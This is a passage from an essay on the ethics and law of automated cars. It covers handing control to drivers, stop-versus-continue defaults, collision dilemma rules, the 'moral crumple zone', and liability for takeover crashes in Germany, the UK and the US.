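A remote assistant can look through the car's cameras, identify an object, confirm that a road is open or suggest a new path. The car's software normally continues to steer, brake and watch for hazards. If a person steers and brakes from a distance instead, this is called *remote driving*, and it requires a fast and reliable connection throughout.

Remote assistance works well when the car has already stopped safely, as in SAE's example of the driverless car at unannounced roadworks. It is much less useful in an emergency. An assistant who needs ten seconds to connect, look at the pictures and answer is no faster than a slow Level 3 driver. The Cruise taxi began to pull over within seconds of hitting the woman, so an assistant would have had very little time to understand the situation and stop the car.

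One assistant can serve many cars only if they rarely need help at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 assistants take 30 seconds for each request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If a power cut causes 100 requests a minute, 600 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next one to stop will wait 15 minutes for an answer. A system that works well every day can therefore fail when a whole city has the same problem. The operator can pay for more assistants, who will have little to do on most days, or let the cars decide more for themselves, which exposes other road users to the risk that the cars will decide wrongly.

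#### Why stopping is still usually safer

Stopping is still a reasonable default. Braking reduces the car's energy if it hits somebody and gives everybody more time to react. Davnall argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) that if a car faces a dilemma, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. A tyre has limited grip, so a car that uses some of it to turn has less left for slowing down. The car also has too little information about the likely outcomes to predict reliably that a swerve would help.

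Davnall's argument concerns the moments before an impact and does not show that a car should remain in a traffic lane afterwards. The best evidence that it should is probably Waymo's overall record. Its taxis stop when they cannot continue, and they still have far fewer serious crashes than Waymo estimates for human drivers on the same city streets. If the taxis often stopped in dangerous places, one would expect more front-to-rear crashes with injuries, but these are about half as common. The record supports the default only indirectly, because it does not separate crashes after such stops from other crashes. News coverage of the power cut described traffic jams but no injuries caused by the stalled taxis.

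Stopping is much more dangerous on a motorway, where both Fords using BlueCruise hit cars stopped in a traffic lane. Suppose a car develops a sensor fault two kilometres before a lay-by, and driving there slowly carries a 20 in 100,000 chance of a serious crash. Waiting in the lane might carry a chance of 1 in 100,000 on a city street and 100 in 100,000 on a dark motorway. With these invented figures, the car should stop in the city but continue to the lay-by on the motorway.

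The two options also endanger different people. If the car stops, its own passengers and the people behind are most at risk. If it drives on, people ahead whom its faulty sensor may miss are also at risk. Even a designer who minimises the total risk will sometimes have to increase the risk to one of these groups, as with the cyclist and the passengers.

### Choosing the domain and the warning time

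Before a car is on the road, its designers decide where it may drive itself and how long the driver will have to take over. These decisions largely determine who is at risk when the driver is not ready.

Suppose a fleet issues a million takeover requests a year, and 5 per cent of drivers fail to respond within seven seconds, 2 per cent within ten and 1 per cent within fifteen. If the cars stop whenever the time runs out, there will be 50,000 stops a year with a time budget of seven seconds, 20,000 with ten and 10,000 with fifteen. If one stop in 10,000 leads to a serious crash, there will be five serious crashes a year with the shortest budget, two with the middle one and one with the longest. All these figures are invented. The victims could include people in the cars behind, who had no say in the time budget and did not benefit from the driver being free to read.

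A longer time budget has drawbacks too. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 540 metres in fifteen seconds, much further than the 150 metres at which Regulation 157 requires it to detect what is ahead. To give fifteen seconds' warning of an unexpected obstacle, the manufacturer would have to fit better sensors or make the car drive more slowly. Buyers would then pay more or arrive later, while much of the benefit would go to other people. A budget that suits the average driver also leaves more of the risk with drivers who are slower to take over, such as the older readers in Li's experiment, and with the people near them.

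Holstein and colleagues make a similar point about equipment. They consider it an ethical issue when a manufacturer chooses a cheaper technology over a more expensive one that would substantially improve the car's decisions. They also ask how long owners should be allowed to use cars with outdated safety equipment.

A narrow domain does not always reduce risk. Suppose automated cars would have three serious crashes per 100 million kilometres in rain and one in dry weather, while human drivers have five in rain. A manufacturer that excludes rain from the domain will have a better safety record, but more people will be hurt, because they will drive themselves whenever it rains. If it starts to rain during a trip, the car will also have to hand over control on a wet road. If automated cars instead had seven crashes in rain, excluding it would protect people. Designers need to know these rates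 to tell whether a restriction makes traffic safer or only improves the manufacturer's safety record.

### Whether these are only engineering trade-offs

Engineers routinely make compromises of this kind, weighing safety against cost when they choose the strength of a bridge or the thickness of a car door, and few people call this a moral dilemma. One could say the same about passing distances and time budgets, and conclude that the handover proposal has dealt with the moral problem and left only technical ones.

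Some improvements make everyone safer and need no moral theory to justify them. In Geisslinger's simulations, both planners that accounted for risk did better for all groups than the one that ignored it. A programmer who sets a 1.5-metre gap for passing cyclists does not intend to hit anyone, and nearly every pass will end without a collision. Setting that gap is quite different from deciding that a car should hit a particular motorcyclist, and it would be unfair to call it planning a cyclist's death.

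But a trade-off can be both technical and moral. Engineers can estimate how many collisions will happen at 1.5 and at 2 metres. Two engineers who agree on these estimates can still disagree about which distance to choose, because one cares more about the total harm and the other about the person most at risk. More testing would not settle their disagreement. Even small risks lead to injuries when millions of cars take them every day. The risks and benefits are also shared unequally. A person who cycles to work and never uses an automated car bears the risk of being overtaken by one without getting any of the benefits.

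Public authorities already make similar decisions. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that authorities implicitly weigh acceptable risk against the flow of traffic when they set a speed limit in a town. Traffic engineers can predict the effects of lowering the limit from 50 to 30 km/h, but residents still argue about whether the extra safety is worth the delay, and hardly anyone thinks the argument is purely technical.

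Choosing a time budget resembles choosing the training data that Basl and Behrends discuss, because one choice affects many situations. A manufacturer that chooses ten seconds does so for every driver, every road in the domain and everyone nearby. The driver cannot make this choice when the alert sounds, because the manufacturer has already set how much time she has.

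## Who should make the choice, and who answers for it

The manufacturer decides how much time the driver gets, but a defender of handover can still say that the driver should make any choice between harms that comes up in that time. This is premise (4) of the handover argument, that it is better for a human to make the choice than for software to. The premise could be true even if drivers seldom have time to choose. It would then matter in the few cases where they do, such as brake failure on a long descent.

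### The case for a human choice

Lawyers discussed drivers who must hit somebody long before anyone built an automated car. The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair recounts two German examples in *How to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars*. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a car that can no longer stop but can still turn, with people ahead and on both sides. He asked whether a court could punish the driver for steering into one of them, and answered "certainly not". In 1951 Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel did not think the official was culpable either.

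The German ethics commission of 2017 took a similar view. It held that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. A court judges her afterwards in light of the circumstances. The commission thought that programmers could not readily turn such judgments into general instructions. This is probably the best argument for premise (4), because it gives legal support to the distinction between a driver who reacts in panic and a programmer who plans a collision.

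The commission also held that a genuine choice between lives depends on the specific situation. A driver may notice something that no programmer foresaw, for example that the pedestrian on the left is already jumping out of the way.

A court can also hold a driver accountable by questioning her, hearing her reasons and punishing her. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) criticises blaming operators for accidents they could barely control, but accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice.

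### Judgement takes time, but the excuse depends on having none

It is hard for a handover to secure both the driver's judgement and the court's lenience. Suppose the driver has fifteen seconds to look around, compares the danger to her passengers with the danger to a motorcyclist, and steers into the motorcyclist. She has used her judgement, but she has also planned the collision, much as a programmer would have. If she has only one second, a court will probably excuse her, but she will have acted by reflex. There may be cases in between, where she has time for some thought but is under enough pressure to be partly excused, but measured takeover times suggest that they are rare. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) also doubts that handover is workable in a dilemma, given the evidence about how long drivers need.

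A driver's excuse is also a poor reason to design a car to hand over control. Kohler and Welzel were asking whether to punish someone who had already acted. As Kirchmair points out, lawmakers have to decide in advance what the car should do, and deciding whether to punish a person does not settle that. We might excuse a surgeon who makes a mistake after a sudden call at night, but not a hospital that called its surgeons at the last minute so that nobody could blame them for their mistakes. Likewise, a manufacturer that hands dilemmas to a hurried driver has planned for a hurried person to act.

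Kirchmair calls the ability to decide in advance both a gift and a burden, because it may allow a car to save people whom a startled driver would hit. He argues that neither companies, including manufacturers, nor private individuals may decide who lives and who dies, except in emergencies such as when their own lives are at stake, and that the law must therefore provide the answer.

### The moral crumple zone

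A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having only limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. No instrument showed the water level directly, so they had inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also put up with a recurring blockage in the pipes for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error.

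Elish finds the same pattern after the crash of Air France 447. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. A typical report didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had known about icing in the speed probes and had begun to replace them. Under American rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Elish adds that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be blamed under that standard. A Level 3 car that gives its driver ten seconds to take over could put her in the same position.

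Within days of the 2018 Tempe crash, the local police chief said Uber would likely not be at fault. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty. Her inattention was partly to blame, but so were Uber's decisions about the software and emergency braking.

Elish writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She also gives a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer, gave several patients massive overdoses of radiation because of a software error. The technicians could not have known, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

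Applying the idea to handover means comparing how much control a driver had with how much blame she receives. A driver who gets a minute's warning of roadworks and then hits a cone has plenty of control, and it is fair to blame her. A driver who gets control one second before an unavoidable crash has almost none. If people blame her because the data recorder shows she was driving, she is a moral crumple zone, whether or not the manufacturer intended it.

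### When a driver can have a duty to intervene

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin consider whether the law may require users to watch the road and intervene to prevent accidents. They think such a duty is legitimate only if users have a real chance to intervene. They consider it a form of defamation to say that someone caused a death by not paying attention when attention would not have helped.

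They doubt that users will still have a chance to intervene as the cars improve. Dangerous situations will become rarer and harder to predict, and people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. A duty to intervene would also remove much of the benefit of automation, since a blind person could not use the car alone and nobody could sleep in it.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore consider making users pay for accidents without blaming them. One version would charge the person whose car crashed. They reject it because she took the same risk as every other user and merely had worse luck. They accept a version in which all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

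A Level 3 driver has a narrower duty than the one they discuss, because she only has to respond to an alert or an obvious fault. By their test, she can legitimately be expected to respond to a takeover request at roadworks, when most drivers can do so in time, but not to choose well between victims in the last second or two. The case is different for a driver who was asleep or drunk when the request came, because she had already given up her chance to respond.

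### A fixed default: stay in the lane and brake

If neither the driver nor the programmer should pick a victim in each case, the car could follow a simple rule. Lawlor, who assumes a car with no driver, argues that it should not swerve in a dilemma if swerving would put other people at risk. He grants, for the sake of argument, that it is right to divert the trolley in Switch so that one person dies instead of five, but tries to show that a car should still stay in its lane.

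In his main example, set on British roads, seven adults are waiting to cross. One runs and clears the approaching car's lane. Five follow her too late and are still in the lane, while the seventh waits on the pavement. The car cannot stop in time. It can brake in its lane and hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left onto the pavement and hit the person who waited.

Swerving left or right would kill the same number of people, and fewer than braking would, but most people will find it much worse to drive onto the pavement. The difference between left and right disappears if we replace the road with three railway tracks. Lawlor explains this by calling the pavement a *safe space*, where people are entitled to be safe from cars even when a car could save more lives by driving there. He extends the idea to the first runner, who judged the gap correctly and was out of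 the car's way. If cars swerved to save the larger group, the five who followed her would in effect get her killed.

Lawlor prefers a rule based on where people are to one based on the five's recklessness, because a car cannot tell who is responsible. In another of his cases, a violent gust blows two pedestrians into the road. The software could hardly distinguish them from people who had stepped out carelessly, but it can detect that they are in its lane and that somebody else is on the pavement.

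The rule's obvious drawback is that four more people die in his main example than if the car had swerved. It also gives a small child who has run after a ball no more protection than a reckless adult. Its advantage is that the car needs to detect only where people are, which it can do much better than estimate how badly each of them would be hurt. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reaches a similar conclusion on engineering grounds, arguing that braking should be the default in a crash. He also notes that Thomson, who made the argument for diverting the trolley famous, later gave up the view that a bystander may divert it.

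### The duties a driver already has

The engineer Chris Gerdes of Stanford University and colleagues at Ford base their rule on existing traffic law. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe driving as a social contract in which every road user owes the others a *duty of care*, meaning a duty to act with reasonable care to avoid hurting them. They derive three rules for the car, in order of priority:

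1. Keep the duty of care to every road user, and never breach the duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
2. Break a specific traffic rule if this is necessary to avoid an imminent collision and does not breach the duty to anyone else.
3. Otherwise, obey the traffic rules.

Suppose a cyclist swerves into the car's lane. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car should cross the solid line to avoid him. If a car is coming the other way, it should brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane. Gerdes says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that the car should try to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else.

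American courts already allow the second rule in some form. A Texas court held in 2016 that drivers commit no offence by leaving their lane when this is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed. Many states also recognise a defence of necessity. In Florida the danger must be real and imminent, the defendant must not have caused it intentionally, she must have had no reasonable alternative, and the harm she avoided must outweigh the harm she caused.

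D'Amato and colleagues turn the duty of care into software by defining a zone around the car whose size depends on speed, the road surface and the kind of road user nearby. If another road user is inside the zone, somebody has breached a duty of care. The zone should not be too large, or the car could miss a chance to steer safely around a danger.

Their first rule is strict because it counts any collision as harm. Suppose a child runs out in front of the car, and the car can avoid her only by scraping the door of a van in the next lane. The van's driver would probably not be hurt, yet the rule appears to forbid scraping his van even to save the child's life. A human driver who scraped the van would get more thanks than blame. The rule could allow a small breach to prevent a death, but then the software would have to compare harms again, which Gerdes wants to avoid.

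Settling the conflict with whoever created it does not always help either. If the car's own brakes fail in front of a pedestrian crossing, the pedestrian has done nothing wrong, but the rule still forbids the car from swerving into someone else. Here the rule amounts to Lawlor's default and needs his kind of argument to support it.

### Germany's rules on dilemmas

Germany was the first country to write rules for such cases into law. Its 2021 act adopts the ethics commission's ban on distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or gender, and its principle that human life comes before animals and property. The act also requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm.

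A 2022 decree added a rule that a self-driving car must not put its occupants' safety ahead of the safety of people outside it. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative's 2016 statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

Neither text says whether a car may kill one person to save five. The commission could not agree on this. Some of its reasoning followed a 2006 judgment by the German constitutional court, which held that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court reasoned that this would treat the passengers as mere instruments. But the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, since nobody knows in advance who the victims will be.

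Kirchmair regards this as the act's main gap. Many different programs would satisfy the rules, so a private company still decides whether to save the larger group. He favours a rule justified by the legislature, and sees a good case for saving the larger group. Suppose six people know that five of them will be in the car's lane and one beside it, but not who will be where. Each has a five in six chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and a one in six chance if it swerves, so all six have a reason to prefer a car that swerves.

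The calculation works only if everybody is equally likely to be in each position. People on the pavement may rarely be among the larger group in the road, and someone who never uses a car benefits less from the arrangement than someone who does. Most German legal scholars think that offsetting lives against each other always violates human dignity. Kirchmair thinks the European Convention on Human Rights neither requires nor forbids such a program, and that only a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights is likely to settle the question.

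The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also ban weighing people's personal characteristics or putting the vehicle's occupants first, and they too don't address whether the number of people at risk may count. As of 2023, Kirchmair had found no federal or state rule on dilemmas in the United States.

The table compares the proposals in three cases. The German column includes the decree.

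| Situation | Lawlor | D'Amato and colleagues | German rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist in the lane, with the next lane empty | Swerve | Swerve, even across a solid line | Avoid the harm |
| Five people in the lane and one on the pavement | Stay in the lane and brake | Stay in the lane and brake | No rule about numbers |
| A steel beam in the lane and a motorcyclist beside the car | Stay in the lane and brake | Stay in the lane and brake | Do not put the passengers' lives before the motorcyclist's |

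The German dilemma rules also do not cover Level 3, which matters for handover. They apply to cars with an "autonomous driving function", which need no driver. For Level 3 lane keeping, the closest thing to a dilemma rule is paragraph 5.1.1 of UN Regulation 157, which requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one". This agrees with the regulation's limits on emergency swerves, but it does not settle what the car should do if two people are in its path and it can miss only one of them.

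A public rule of this kind partly answers the argument for leaving the choice to a human. Citizens can read the rule before anybody is hurt, a parliament can change it, and a victim's family knows whose decision to challenge. None of this is true of a driver's reflex. However, a rule will sometimes lead to a bad result that a person with time to think would have avoided.

### Who is liable before, during and after a takeover request

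After a crash, prosecutors may ask whether anyone committed an offence, and the injured person will want to know who pays. The answers can differ, because an insurer may have to pay even if nobody did anything wrong.

#### Germany

In Germany, a person who switches on a Level 3 system legally remains the driver while the system steers. She may turn away from the traffic but must stay ready to notice an alert. When the system signals her to take over, she must do so "without delay", which in German law means without culpable delay, so she should have a moment to look around. She must also take over if it is obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended.

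The car's registered keeper is liable for injuries whether or not he was at fault, and compulsory insurance covers this. The limit for deaths and injuries in one accident is normally €5 million, but €10 million if the use of the automated system caused the harm. The driver is also liable unless she can show she was not at fault. If the system was defective, the insurer can try to recover its money from the manufacturer. New EU liability rules for products put on the market after 9 December 2026 make clear that software counts as a product.

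#### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of *user-in-charge*, the person in the driver's seat while an authorised system drives. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. A company, usually the manufacturer, is responsible instead, and a regulator can fine it. The user-in-charge must still insure the car and keep it roadworthy. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

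The user's immunity lasts for a set period after a takeover request, or until she takes control if that is sooner. After that, she can be prosecuted for how the car drives, even if she has not touched the wheel. The car must still be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond.

Under an earlier act of 2018, the insurer pays people injured by an automated car that was driving itself, even if the car only partly caused the accident. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible. Injured people therefore do not have to prove that the software was defective before being paid.

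#### The United States

American liability law varies from state to state. Florida traffic law treats an automated driving system as the operator while it is switched on. Injured people can generally sue a driver for negligence and a manufacturer for a defective design or inadequate warnings. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* argued in 2014 that existing law could handle automated cars with few changes.

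A recent case shows how a jury may divide the blame. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control.

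In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla blamed the driver alone and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, but a higher court could still reduce or reverse it.

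McGee was plainly at fault and accepted blame, but the jury also considered how Tesla had designed and promoted the system, and did not treat him as a moral crumple zone. But this is one verdict about a Level 2 system, and two Californian juries had found in Tesla's favour in 2023.

### One crash under three legal systems

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 60 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway when its sensors detect that roadworks have closed the lane ahead. It asks the driver, who is reading, to take over. After four seconds she takes the wheel and steers into the next lane. Within a second she hits a motorcyclist she had not seen and breaks his leg.

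| | Germany | United Kingdom, once the Act is in force | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | She is the driver in law but may look away | She is immune from prosecution for how the car drives | Depends on the state; in Florida the system is the operator |
| From the request to the fourth second | She must take over without delay | She is still immune | The same rules apply; the timing and clarity of the alert may become evidence against the manufacturer |
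| In the fifth second | She must show that she was not at fault to avoid paying damages | Her immunity has ended | A court can judge her for negligence |
| Who is likely to pay the motorcyclist first | The keeper's insurer | The car's insurer | The driver's insurer, up to the limit of the policy |

In Germany, four seconds is probably quick enough. The harder question is whether she should have checked the next lane before steering. She could argue that the alert came too suddenly, but the motorcyclist's lawyer would reply that the car was still braking for the roadworks and that she didn't need to change lanes yet. To convict her of negligently injuring him, prosecutors would have to prove that she could and should have avoided it.

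In the United Kingdom, she loses her immunity by responding promptly, though she would still have been immune if she had kept reading for another second. To decide whether she committed the offence of careless driving, a court would compare her with a competent and careful driver in the same circumstances, and it should take into account that she had been in control for less than a second. She could also point to anything the system did wrong before she took over. The insurer would pay the motorcyclist in either case, but it would have to establish whether the automated system had partly caused the crash before claiming from the manufacturer.

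Courts in many US states tell juries to make allowance for someone who faces a sudden emergency she did not create. Premise (4) relies on this lenience towards split-second reactions. It may help the driver, but it does nothing for the motorcyclist, who may then have to prove that the manufacturer gave the alert too late or designed it badly. That would require expert witnesses and access to the car's data, and could take years.

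In all three countries, the time of the takeover will be important evidence. But a log that shows she was in control from the fourth second cannot prove that she had a real chance to see the motorcyclist. A court would also have to find out where he was, when he came into view and what she could have taken in during the four seconds after she looked up from her book.
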